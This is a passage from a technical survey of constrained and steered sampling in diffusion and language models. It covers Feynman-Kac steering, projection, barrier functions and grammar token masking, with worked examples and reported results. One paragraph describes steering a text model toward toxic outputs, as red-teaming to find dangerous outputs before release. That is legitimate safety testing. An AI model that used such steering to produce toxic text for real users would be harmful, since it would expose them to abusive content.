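Gradient guidance needs a differentiable test, but many useful tests, such as running a program or asking another model for a verdict, provide no gradient. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a method called Feynman-Kac steering. The particles can follow the base model without guidance, in which case p/q = 1 and the steering comes only from resampling.

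The target is the tilted distribution p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)), where r is a reward for the finished sample and λ sets its strength. At each step, the particle's weight is

G_t · p(new | old) / q(new | old),

where G_t is a function called a potential. Any potentials will do if they satisfy one condition: along every path, their product must equal exp(λ · r(x)). The name comes from the Feynman-Kac formula, which relates weighted random paths to differential equations.

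One choice of potential is the exponential of λ times the increase in predicted reward since the previous step. These factors cancel along the path in the same way as the ratios of ĥ. If the reward has a maximum, however, a particle that reaches it early cannot improve further, so later factors cannot raise its weight. Singhal and colleagues therefore also use the highest reward predicted so far. The final potential must then divide out all the earlier ones to keep the target correct. With either choice, the particles converge to the tilted distribution as their number grows.

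Like other tilts with positive weights, this target does not enforce a hard constraint, but it can favor high-reward samples very strongly. For image generation, Singhal and colleagues set λ = 10 with a reward model whose scores run from −2 to 2, so one extra point of reward multiplies an image's weight by about 22,000.

Four particles cannot represent such a target well, and four is the number in their main experiment. The base sampler also already used classifier-free guidance at a scale of 7.5, so p was itself a guided distribution. They scored the highest-reward particle on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for:

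| Model | One sample | Best of four independent samples | Steering with four particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Between 77% and 97% of the improvement comes simply from picking the best of four. Resampling along the way adds a little more.

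Steering adds much more when the wanted outputs are rare. Singhal and colleagues steered a small text diffusion model toward toxic language, as a way to find dangerous outputs before release. The classifier that supplied the reward rated only 0.3% of the model's unsteered texts as toxic. The best of eight independent samples was toxic 3.7% of the time, and steering with eight particles raised this to 53.4%. Averaging the reward over several possible completions, which gives a better estimate of the final reward midway through sampling, raised it to 64.7%. A second classifier, not used for steering, rated only 51.7% of these last samples as toxic, so part of the gain was specific to the first classifier.

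### Making classifier-free guidance reach its stated target

Classifier-free guidance uses the score of a tilted distribution at each noise level but does not sample from that distribution at the end. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, calculate the weights that close the gap. The guided sampler runs unchanged, with s_c as the conditional score and s_u as the unconditional one, and each particle's log-weight grows at the rate

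½ · γ(γ − 1) · g(t)² · |s_c − s_u|².

This is the penalty that Jiang and Ma found in the deterministic sampler's output, but with the opposite sign and along a noisy path. The weights therefore increase the share of outputs that guidance made too rare. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the stochastic sampler has a variance of 0.3875. With enough particles and small enough steps, weighting would raise it to 0.5, the variance of the tilted distribution. For a hard constraint, the weights would also remove the crowding at the far edge of S.

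This guarantee is more fragile than that of the Twisted Diffusion Sampler because its derivation assumes that s_c and s_u are the exact scores of the noised distributions. Errors in either one change the distribution that the particles converge to. In the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, the weights are computed by comparing two known normal distributions, and errors in the score network leave the target unchanged.

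The formula may also explain why high guidance scales are difficult to correct. Raising γ from 5.5 to 7.5 increases the factor ½ · γ(γ − 1) from 12.4 to 24.4, which roughly doubles the differences between the particles' log-weights. Skreta and colleagues found that 5.5 gave the best-looking images with Stable Diffusion XL. But even at that scale, resampling left a batch of nearly identical images, so they kept only one image from each run of 64 particles.

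On eight prompts that asked for two objects in two different colours, the GenEval score rose from 0.16 with ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 to 0.27 with the correction at a scale of 5.5. Because the scale changed too, the correction may not account for the whole gain. A modified version reached 0.28 and produced more varied images. It divides the log-weights by a constant and resamples during only part of the process, so it no longer targets the exact distribution.

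A simulated physical system of 13 interacting particles provides a better test of whether the sampled distribution is right than image scores, which reveal little about it. The diffusion model had learned the system's arrangements at a temperature of 2, and the sampler had to produce those at 0.8, which means raising the learned density to the power 2.5. The Wasserstein-2 distance between the generated and reference distributions of interparticle distances was 0.189 without the correction and 0.048 with it.

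Skreta and colleagues derive separate weights for powers, products and the weighted averages that guidance uses. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) allows any positive, differentiable function of several models' densities, such as a mixture or a ratio, with an optional reward. The method needs the value of each model's density along the particle's path, which it calculates by integrating the density's changes as the particle moves. Mattar and Freedman have so far tested it on Gaussian distributions and handwritten digits.

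The safe distribution from the last section is proportional to p(x) − (1 − ρ) · p_unsafe(x), so it almost fits this scheme. But the theorem applies only to positive functions, and this difference is zero on unsafe images. A small error in either density could make the difference negative.

### Keeping one sample

The limit theorems describe a weighted population, but users often want a single output. Return to the four-output model from the start, where conditioning gives C a probability of 0.8 and D a probability of 0.2. Suppose that a guided sampler produces them equally often, so that the correct weights are 1.6 and 0.4. The user can draw one particle in proportion to the weights or keep the particle with the highest weight:

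| Particles | Chance of C when drawing by weight | Chance of C when keeping the highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 74% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | over 99.9% |

As the number of particles grows, drawing one in proportion to its weight approaches the correct 80%, while always keeping the one with the highest weight moves further from it. For their GenEval results, Singhal and colleagues kept the particle with the highest reward, so those results measure how well SMC searches for good images, not how well it samples from the tilted distribution. Independent samples also require separate runs, because particles from the same run share ancestors.

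In *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) use SMC to generate robot grasps for instructions such as "grasp the handle but avoid the body". Existing models learn from instructions that name only parts to touch, and they often grasp the forbidden part. Their method pushes a predicted contact point away when it comes too close to that part. It also resamples twice during generation, dropping grasps that are likely to violate the instruction and duplicating others, and adds a little noise so that the copies separate. The violation rate was 17.2%, compared with 57.9% for the best existing model.

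The resampling weights depend only on the best safety score each particle has achieved so far. They omit the ratio p/q, and no final factor divides out the earlier scores, so the particles do not converge to the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic. At the end, a geometric check selects a grasp that keeps a set distance from the forbidden part. If no grasp does, the check relaxes the distance and returns the least bad candidate. If it returned no grasp instead, the method would have a support guarantee, at least for the region the vision model had marked as forbidden.

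## What do projection and barrier methods guarantee?

Some constraints are explicit geometric rules, such as staying outside an obstacle or keeping a temperature below a limit. A sampler can enforce these by moving any sample that violates them into S, without weights or retries. Such methods are designed to provide a support guarantee, but they can distribute samples over S in the wrong proportions.

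### Projecting the finished sample

Projection replaces a sample outside S with the nearest point of S and leaves samples inside S unchanged. Suppose the base model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution and S contains every x up to 1, so ρ = 0.841. Projection then maps every x above 1 to 1. Another simple repair reflects each such x across the boundary, replacing it with 2 − x.

| Distribution | Exactly 1 | From 0.9 to 1 | Mean |
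|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Projection of the final sample | 15.9% | 18.4% | −0.083 |
| Reflection of the final sample | 0 | 4.8% | −0.167 |
| Conditional | 0 | 3.0% | −0.288 |

Every sample from the last three distributions satisfies the constraint. But an engineer who used the projected samples to estimate how often a machine runs within 0.1 of its limit would get 18.4% instead of 3.0%.

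Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, prove that this happens in general. The nearest allowed point to a forbidden sample always lies on the boundary of S, because from any interior point one could move closer to the sample without leaving S. If the base model gives the boundary zero probability, so does the conditional distribution, but projection puts a share 1 − ρ of its samples there. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore exactly 1 − ρ, which is 0.1 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.9999 at ρ = 0.0001.

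Projection moves the base model's samples as little as possible to put them in S, while conditioning gives the distribution on S with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. In the example, conditioning multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/ρ = 1.19, but projection gives the point x = 1 a probability of 15.9% when the base model gave it zero. If the constraint doesn't rule out a harm that occurs at the boundary, projection can make that harm common.

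Projection can also produce outputs unlike anything in the data. Suppose each data point is (−1, −1) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the constraint fixes the first number at 1. Conditioning always returns (1, 1), but projection turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1), so half of its outputs are a pair the base model never generates.

### Projecting at every step

Projecting during generation gives the model a chance to adapt the rest of the sample. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, apply a projection P_S after every update:

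x ← P_S(x + η · s(x, t) + √(2η) · z),

where s is the score, η the step size and z fresh noise. They prove that the samples satisfy the constraint when S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. For other shapes, a numerical solver may fail to find an allowed point.

Obstacles made S non-convex in the path-planning test, but the method still worked. On two maps with obstacles absent from the training data, all of its paths avoided collisions, while a conditional diffusion model avoided them in 77.1% and 53.3% of cases. Both produced paths of about the same length.

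Their theory treats generation as a search for the most likely allowed point, not as sampling from the conditional distribution. In the normal example that point is 0, so a perfect search would return 0 every time. The noise in the actual algorithm prevents this, but the theory gives no reason to expect samples in the right proportions.

The algorithm projects noisy samples onto S, although S describes finished ones. In the normal example, adding noise of variance 1 to the allowed outputs should put about 16% of them above 1. Projection removes this tail, so the sampler works with the wrong distribution at that noise level.

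*Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) tested the method on 24 two-dimensional problems in which S was a set of curves. With a strict tolerance, only 1.4% of its samples satisfied the constraint. The paper also linked each sample to its nearest neighbours in a pool of generated and reference samples. If the distributions match, half of the links should join a generated sample to a reference sample, but only 0.2% did.

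They also describe a procedure that would give the right distribution at each noise level. It repeatedly draws an allowed clean sample from those compatible with the noisy one, then adds the noise back. This draw is intractable, so their method uses an optimiser to find a single allowed candidate, which leaves some bias. The method satisfied the constraint 79.0% of the time, and 37.5% of the links crossed. With two other methods, about the same share of links crossed, but the constraint was satisfied only about 31% of the time.

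For linear constraints, such as filling in an image around known pixels, the source of the error is clearer. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen, 2026) splits the score into two parts. One part moves the known pixels toward their required values and has an exact formula. The other moves the unknown pixels and should depend on the known values, but projection methods use the unconditional score for it. The resulting error is small when, at the noise levels involved, the known pixels add little information about the unknown ones beyond what the noisy image already provides. The paper's method therefore starts denoising at an intermediate noise level, after running Langevin dynamics over the unknown pixels alone. This improved image quality over a strong projection-based method.

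### Reflecting at the boundary

A reflected process bounces off the boundary instead of stopping there. In *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023), a step in direction s that hits a flat wall continues in direction s − 2(s · n)n, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the wall. In the normal example, a step from 0.9 to 1.2 would end at 0.8 with reflection and at 1 with projection.

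Reflection during sampling can produce the conditional distribution exactly. If Langevin dynamics follows the score of p and reflects at the boundary of a connected S, its long-run distribution is p_S. Clipping at every step approaches the same result as the step size shrinks. The samples in the table therefore pile up at 1 because they are projected only once, at the end, and no later step spreads them out.

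Diffusion models add a complication because their score changes with the noise level. *Reflected Diffusion Models* (Lou and Ermon, 2023) handles this by using reflection in both training and sampling. During training, the noise is reflected so that noisy samples never leave S, and the network learns the score of this confined process. The reverse process is also reflected, so its samples always lie in S, and they follow the distribution of the training data if the score is exact. To target p_S, a developer would have to train only on data in S, and a new S would require a new model.

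Many image models already do something similar by clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255 at every step. Lou and Ermon show that this clipping is a discretised reflected process that uses a score trained without reflection. They attribute artefacts such as oversaturated colours to this mismatch.

### A tube that tightens as the noise falls

Control barrier functions come from control engineering, where they keep a machine within safe limits by overriding its controller as little as possible. A barrier function b(x) is positive inside S, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In the normal example, b(x) = 1 − x. The method limits how fast b can fall, so a sample slows down as it approaches the boundary.

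The starting noise is usually outside S, where this rule gives no protection. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, respond with a correction whose strength grows without limit as the deadline approaches. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, instead enlarge S at the start until it contains the sample, then shrink it. Their barrier is

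B(x, t) = b(x) + e(t),

where e begins at the size of the initial violation and falls to zero by the end. If the starting noise is x = 3, then e begins at 2. With a linear schedule, the sample must be at most 3 at the start, at most 2 halfway through and at most 1 at the end.

At each step, the sampler draws its noise, computes where the model would go next, and solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints:

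minimise ½‖u‖² subject to B(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · B(now).

Here u is the push, Δt is the step length and α sets how fast B may fall. The program has a simple solution because it uses a straight-line approximation to B(next). If the model's own step satisfies the condition, u is zero. Otherwise, u points in the direction that increases b fastest and is just large enough to meet the condition.

For example, suppose the tube's upper limit is 2.2 now and 2.1 at the next step, the sample is at 2.0, and αΔt = 0.5. B is now 0.2 and must be at least 0.1 after the step, so the sample may move no higher than 2.0. If the model's step would take the sample to 2.05, the program lowers it to 2.0. If the step would take it to 1.9, the program leaves the step unchanged.

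Theorem 4.2 of the paper states that the final sample lies in S if the exact condition holds at every step and αΔt is at most 1. B starts nonnegative, stays nonnegative at every step, and equals b at the end. This argument holds for every draw of the noise and does not require S to be convex.

The theorem does not fully cover the algorithm because the quadratic program enforces only the approximate condition. The approximate and exact conditions agree when b is linear. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the accumulated error for a curved b, but they report 100% constraint satisfaction in their main experiments, which included images of bedrooms with a prescribed window and a robot that had to push a block smoothly. Over 100 robot episodes, the method had no smoothness violations, while the unmodified model averaged 14 per episode. The task reward stayed at 0.92, and the time per sample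 rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

The theorem's condition cannot have held throughout another experiment, which generated trajectories of a chaotic physical system. The published settings start B at 0.1 and let it fall by at most about 39% over the run, so the exact condition would require a final b of at least 0.06. But b could never exceed 0.001 in this experiment. The perfect satisfaction rate is an empirical result, and a support guarantee still requires testing the finished sample.

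The straight-line approximation may also explain a failure with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates a compressed image and then decodes it. The prescribed window came out blurred and the wrong colour. The approximation is a more likely cause than the one Gadginmath and colleagues give, which is that the decoder is not invertible. They applied the barrier to the decoded image, so the exact condition would have ensured a correct window with any decoder.

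The same rule can exclude allowed outputs. With the published α of 0.5 and a run of length 1, a sample must keep at least about 61% of its initial B. In the normal example, a sample that starts at −1 has B = 2, so it must finish with b of at least 1.21. That puts it at or below −0.21, a limit that the conditional distribution does not impose.

### What the smallest push bounds

Gadginmath and colleagues also claim a limit on how far the method changes the distribution. They state that the KL divergence of the constrained outputs from the base model's is at most

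½ · E[sum over steps of ‖u‖²Δt / g²],

where g sets the amount of noise. On this basis, they argue that the smallest push at each step also adds least to the bound, and that pushes are cheap early on, when g is large.

The bound is wrong for this algorithm. Its proof treats u as a fixed shift of a normal distribution, but the sampler chooses u after seeing the noise. Suppose generation takes a single step, the result without a push is standard normal, and αΔt = 1. The method then moves every result above 1 to exactly 1. The formula gives 0.038, but the true divergence is infinite, because the method gives the point 1 positive probability and the base model gives it zero. The formula's value is also below log(1/ρ) = 0.173, the minimum divergence for any distribution on S.

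The formula does hold if u depends only on the current sample and not on the fresh noise. But then a large enough draw of noise in the last step can carry the sample out of S, so the support guarantee is lost. Even a valid bound would apply to the distance from the base model, not from p_S. Bounding the distance from p_S would require subtracting log(1/ρ), which requires knowing ρ.

Minimising each push separately also differs from minimising the total. In continuous time, among pushes that depend only on the current sample and always end in S, the h-transform has the smallest expected total cost from any given starting point. It steers a sample early, away from regions from which it would probably miss S, while the barrier method acts only when the next step would break its rule. The learned h-transform of Guo and colleagues has a distributional guarantee but no support guarantee, the reverse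 of the barrier method.

### Correcting a path after predicting it

In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2026) question whether a sampler should constrain noisy intermediate samples at all. A robot executes only the finished path, and repeated corrections during generation can trap some waypoints against an obstacle while the others move on. The finished path then avoids the obstacle but has a gap.

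The method uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries noise to data without adding fresh noise. It first predicts a whole path without constraints, usually in one step. It then refines the path with a weakened version of the same velocity, while a quadratic program corrects each waypoint. Early in the refinement, a slack term allows constraint violations so that the program doesn't force abrupt changes.

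Once the slack ends, b must rise at least at the rate k · (δ − b)^r wherever it is below a safety margin δ, with r between 0 and 1. A waypoint then reaches the margin within (δ − b)^(1−r) / (k(1 − r)) units of time. With k = 1, r = ½ and a shortfall of 0.04, the bound is 0.4, so the slack must end by time 0.6 in a correction phase of length 1. The theorem assumes continuous time and covers only the waypoints, so a segment between two safe waypoints could still cross a thin obstacle.

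Gadginmath and colleagues argue for early intervention, but one of their tests supports late correction. They generated a bedroom with a prescribed window and turned the guidance off partway through. The window stayed intact when guidance was off for the last 5% of the run. When it was off for the last 30%, the fine lines in the glass disappeared, and at 60% the view through the window disappeared too. The test used only one image, but it suggests that precise constraints need enforcement until nearly the end.

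Neither method is designed to sample from p_S. If the model draws a path through an obstacle, these methods tend to move the path beside it, whereas conditioning would discard the path and draw from all the allowed ones.

### When a support guarantee is enough

A robot needs one path that avoids a collision, and it usually doesn't matter how often the planner chooses each safe route. The same is true of motor limits and valid pixel values. Since projection puts corrected samples exactly on the boundary, the designer should first enlarge the obstacles by a safety margin. Simulating rare events, estimating risks and preserving the variety of a model's outputs require more than samples that satisfy the constraint, because they also depend on how often each valid sample appears.

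Projection also works where conditioning is undefined. Christopher and colleagues trained a video model only on videos of objects falling under Earth's gravity, then used projection to make the objects fall as they would on the Moon. If the base model never produces such videos, ρ is zero and p_S does not exist, but projection still returns a video that satisfies the constraint.

All these methods need S as a computable function. Projection needs a way to find the nearest allowed point, reflection needs the direction of the boundary, and a barrier needs a value and a gradient. A constraint such as "no violent images" comes with none of these. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using neural classifiers as barriers for such constraints, but several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the quadratic program made no correction.

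## Do token masking and token-level steering sample from the conditional distribution?

A language model chooses one token at a time. Before each choice, token masking sets the probability of every token that would break the constraint to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Like the barrier methods, it can guarantee valid outputs, but generally not in the proportions of the conditional distribution. Steering methods such as FUDGE, DExperts and activation steering instead make some tokens more or less likely without forbidding any.

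### From a grammar to a mask

The constraint is usually a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how a parsing algorithm turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks where the text so far is in the grammar. The sampler uses this position to mask every token that provably leads outside the grammar. For example, after a field name in JSON, a common format for structured data, the sampler allows a colon but not a comma.

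Tokens often do not match the words of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the operator "bvand", which a model may begin with the tokens "b" and "v". At that point "bvor" is still possible, so the sampler has to track unfinished words as well as finished ones.

Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars give the same masks if they define the same set of texts. Rewriting a grammar without changing that set can therefore change the sampler's speed but not its distribution.

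Masking is now in everyday use in systems including the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar and the OpenAI API, for tasks such as writing function calls in JSON (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*). Many systems combine it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard version of this combination samples from the same distribution as masking alone, so adding speculative decoding leaves the bias unchanged.

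### When every output is valid

Alpay and Senturk prove that every text a masked sampler finishes satisfies the constraint if the mask allows only tokens from which a valid text is still reachable and allows the end token only after a complete valid text. A support guarantee therefore needs a checker that recognises dead ends. For example, if the output is three bits and must contain exactly one 1, a checker that only rejects a second 1 would allow 000.

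Some prefixes can still be completed within the constraint, but only badly. Lipkin and colleagues consider a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg" can still obey the rule by ending the word there, but it has no sensible way to continue.

The sampler also has to finish before it reaches the length limit. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can keep opening braces, each of them allowed, until it hits the limit with none closed. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that JSON generation in Outlines could produce endless blank space, so its developers allowed only a single space. Dang and colleagues offer a more general remedy for constraints that a finite automaton can express: masking every token that would leave too little room for a valid ending. This guarantees a valid output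 within the limit, but the mask still does not account for how likely each ending is.

### Three fair bits

Now suppose the model chooses each of the three bits by a fair coin flip and the checker is perfect. The allowed outputs are 001, 010 and 100. Each has probability 1/8 under the base model, so conditioning gives each a probability of 1/3.

Masking does not affect the first bit, because both 0 and 1 can begin an allowed output. If the model writes 1, the mask forces the next two bits to be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. If it writes 0, the second bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the mask forces the third, so 010 and 001 each have probability 1/4.

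In general, masking gives an allowed output x the probability

q(x) = p(x) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_n),

where α_i is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i on the way to x. For 100 the three factors are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, while for each of the other two outputs they are 1, 1 and 1/2. Conditioning divides every allowed output's probability by the same number, ρ. Masking divides by a different product for each output, so outputs become too common if the mask had to remove a lot of probability on the way to them. Guided diffusion at scales above 1 has the opposite bias, because it makes outputs that need more steering too rare.

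Nie and colleagues describe masking as exact conditioning with the wrong success probability h, because it replaces h with 1 wherever some valid completion exists. The true h is 1/4 after a first bit of 1, because the model must then write two zeros, and 1/2 after a first bit of 0, but masking uses 1 for both. Nie and colleagues prove that a masked step is exact only if h is the same for every allowed token, as it is for the second bit when the first bit is 0.

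The bias can grow with length. With twenty fair bits and the same rule, conditioning puts the 1 in each position 5% of the time. Masking puts it in the first position half of the time and in the last position about once in 524,000 outputs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.74, compared with 0.17 for three bits.

Masking also removes the limit on how much an output's probability can rise. Conditioning multiplies that probability by at most 1/ρ, which is 2.67 for the three bits, but masking makes the output 100 four times as likely. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger increase in ordinary code completion. The model had to call a function from the machine-learning library PyTorch to compute the rank of a matrix. It preferred "matrix_rank", which PyTorch 2.0 no longer offers.

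| Function | Base model | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank (removed from the library) | 57.44% | 0 |
| linalg.matrix_rank (correct) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power (valid but wrong) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allowed the token "matrix" because some existing functions begin that way. After writing "matrix_", the model assigned a probability of 99.59% to "rank", but the mask blocked it, leaving "power" as the most likely continuation. Conditioning would have kept the correct function 96 times as likely as "matrix_power", so the probability of "matrix_power" could not have exceeded about 1%.

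### How large the bias is in practice

According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that masking tokens to enforce a grammar does not preserve the model's distribution. The missing factor is each token's "expected future grammaticality", which is the same quantity as h. For the SQLite test files described earlier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that drawing more masked samples did not bring the samples closer to p_S, as one would expect if the error came from bias rather than sampling noise.

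Nie and colleagues computed the exact total variation distance between masked sampling and p_S for small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid texts. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. They also tested strings of balanced brackets, nested at most three deep and at most 16 characters long. With a toy model that often satisfied this rule without masking, the distance was 0.42, and masked outputs averaged 5.9 characters when the correct average was 2.8. With Qwen3-8B, which satisfied the rule about once in ten million attempts, the distance was 0.996. The size of the bias therefore depends on the model as well as the grammar.

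Özgü and colleagues measured the KL divergence of masking from p_S for 14 grammars of formulas about strings of bits, using Mistral-7B. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged 0.16. For four database queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. These figures cover only the valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples, so they leave out any probability that masking gives to outputs the base model almost never writes, such as "matrix_power" in the PyTorch example.

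The bias must be small when the base model almost always satisfies the constraint without masking. Each α is at most 1, so masking never makes an allowed output less likely than it was under the base model, and neither does conditioning. Both distributions therefore contain all of the base model's probability on S, which is ρ in total, and can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 1 − ρ. Their total variation distance is at most 1 − ρ. If a model follows the required format 99% of the time without help, masking is within 0.01 of exact conditioning. At ρ = 0.0001, the bound is almost 1 and so is almost uninformative.

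### Whether the bias reduces accuracy

Many users of masking want one correct answer and do not care about the distribution. For them, most of the loss that people attribute to masking seems to have other causes.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format such as JSON or XML, both with and without masking. Across six open models and three reasoning benchmarks, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two commercial models from 2025, did slightly better with masked JSON than with free answers. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics problems when it had to write XML under a grammar, compared with 2.7 points when the prompt only asked for XML.

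Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking a final answer cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, the correct answer satisfies the constraint, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. The proof uses the fact that masking never makes an allowed output less likely. In one of their tests, a two-billion-parameter model had to join the last letters of four names. Restricting its answer to exactly four letters, in the required format, raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%.

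This does not contradict the 1.6-point loss, because Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format. It also does not show that the bias is harmless, since it compares masking only with the unmasked model. In the PyTorch example, masking made the correct function more likely, as the proof implies, but only by 0.91 percentage points.

Errors that seem to come from a mask can also occur under exact conditioning. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute lost accuracy to steps at which the allowed tokens have little probability, such as an opening brace when the model is more likely to begin with "Ok". They let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then apply the mask with the draft in context. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2%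 to 39.0%. But if every valid output must begin with the same brace, forcing it does not change the relative probabilities of those outputs, and exact conditioning would force it as well. Much of the gain probably comes from letting the model reason before it answers.

Methods that correct the bias provide better evidence that the bias itself causes errors. AdapTrack can return to an earlier token when the mask rules out most of the model's probability for the next token. On real code that used renamed functions, it chose the right function up to 39% more often than masking did, in relative terms. Its largest relative gains on two general programming benchmarks were 7.8% and 6.4%. The bias also matters when users need varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used generated files to search for software bugs, and files from a sampler closer to p_S exercised more of the program's code than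 files generated with masking.

A sampler can be more accurate without being closer to the base model's p_S. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to work better under a grammar, which changes the model and therefore p_S. The training improved masked output by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks. On two of them, masking with the trained model matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which aims at the original model's p_S and generated ten times as much text.

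An incomplete checker can do more damage than the bias. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules but supports only part of the language. With Qwen-2.5-32B, 72.3% of masked programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% of unmasked ones. The checker rejects any call to a function that the program defines later, although TypeScript allows this. In one case the model began to write "isPalindrome", a function it had not yet defined. The mask blocked the name after "is", and the model wrote "isNaN", an existing function that checks something else. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

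The proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not apply here, because the mask excluded correct programs. Biagiola and colleagues tested masking on a simpler format, TOML, with a checker that accepted every valid text. Masking improved results there, by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a large model to 54% for a small one. Removing features from that checker reduced performance by up to 97%. Even exact conditioning would never return a program that the checker wrongly rejects.

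### FUDGE and learned success probabilities

A method can correct the bias of masking by estimating h. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to look at an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will have a wanted property, such as a formal style. At each step it gives token v a probability proportional to

p(v | prefix) · ĥ(prefix + v),

where ĥ is the classifier's prediction. If ĥ equals h, this is the h-transform and FUDGE samples exactly from the conditional distribution.

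As with diffusion models, the classifier has to learn how often the base model's own continuations satisfy the constraint, which can differ from how often human-written ones do. FUDGE scores only the most probable next tokens, because running the classifier on the whole vocabulary would take too long. A classifier rarely returns exactly zero, so FUDGE has no support guarantee without a mask or a final test.

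Small prediction errors matter most when success is rare. Nie and colleagues prove that if every prediction is within δ of h, the total variation error at one step is at most δ/(h̄ − δ), where h̄ is the average of h over the masked choices. With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.02 when h̄ = 0.5, but it is 1 when h̄ = 0.02, which guarantees nothing. Errors can also add up over the steps of a long text.

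Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, applies the same idea to grammars. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unmasked texts from the base model and recorded whether each was valid. They then trained a small model to predict validity from the next token and the parser's record of the text so far. The texts are the right training examples because they come from the base model, but the parser's record omits details that may affect h. SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by the small model's prediction, so it keeps the mask's support guarantee.

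With logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction methods, the average KL divergence over the 14 grammars fell from 0.16 to 0.04. This version improved on masking for 12 of the 14 grammars and for three of the four database queries. On the fourth query, which combined two tables, it raised the divergence from 0.25 to 0.38. On the bit-string grammars it took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, possibly because it avoided choices that lead to long outputs. It needs enough valid examples to learn from, and for the SQLite files, 1,000 texts would contain only about four.

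### DExperts and classifier-free guidance for text

Liu and colleagues proposed DExperts in 2021 as a way to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. It uses two further language models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. It gives the next token a probability proportional to

p(v) · [p_expert(v) / p_anti(v)]^a,

where every probability depends on the prefix and a sets the strength. Suppose that the two models are perfect, so that they give the base model's own distributions over successful and unsuccessful texts. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then proportional to h/(1 − h), evaluated after adding v. At a = 1, DExperts therefore weights tokens by the odds of success instead of the probability.

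The difference is large when success is likely and small when it is unlikely, because the odds and the probability are then almost equal. If one token leads to a safe text 99% of the time and another 90% of the time, conditioning raises the first token's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.1, but DExperts raises it by a factor of 11. Even perfect experts would therefore distort the choice between acceptable tokens on ordinary prompts, where nearly every continuation is safe.

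Sanchez and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance to language models in 2023. Their method compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction c and uses

p(v)^(1−γ) · p(v | c)^γ,

normalised at each step. If p(v | c) were the exact conditional probability, each token would receive the weight p(v) · h^γ. The three-bit example then shows how all these methods are related:

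| Method, with perfect components | Factor multiplying p(v) | 001 | 010 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 1 if h is above 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| FUDGE, or guidance with γ = 1 | h | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
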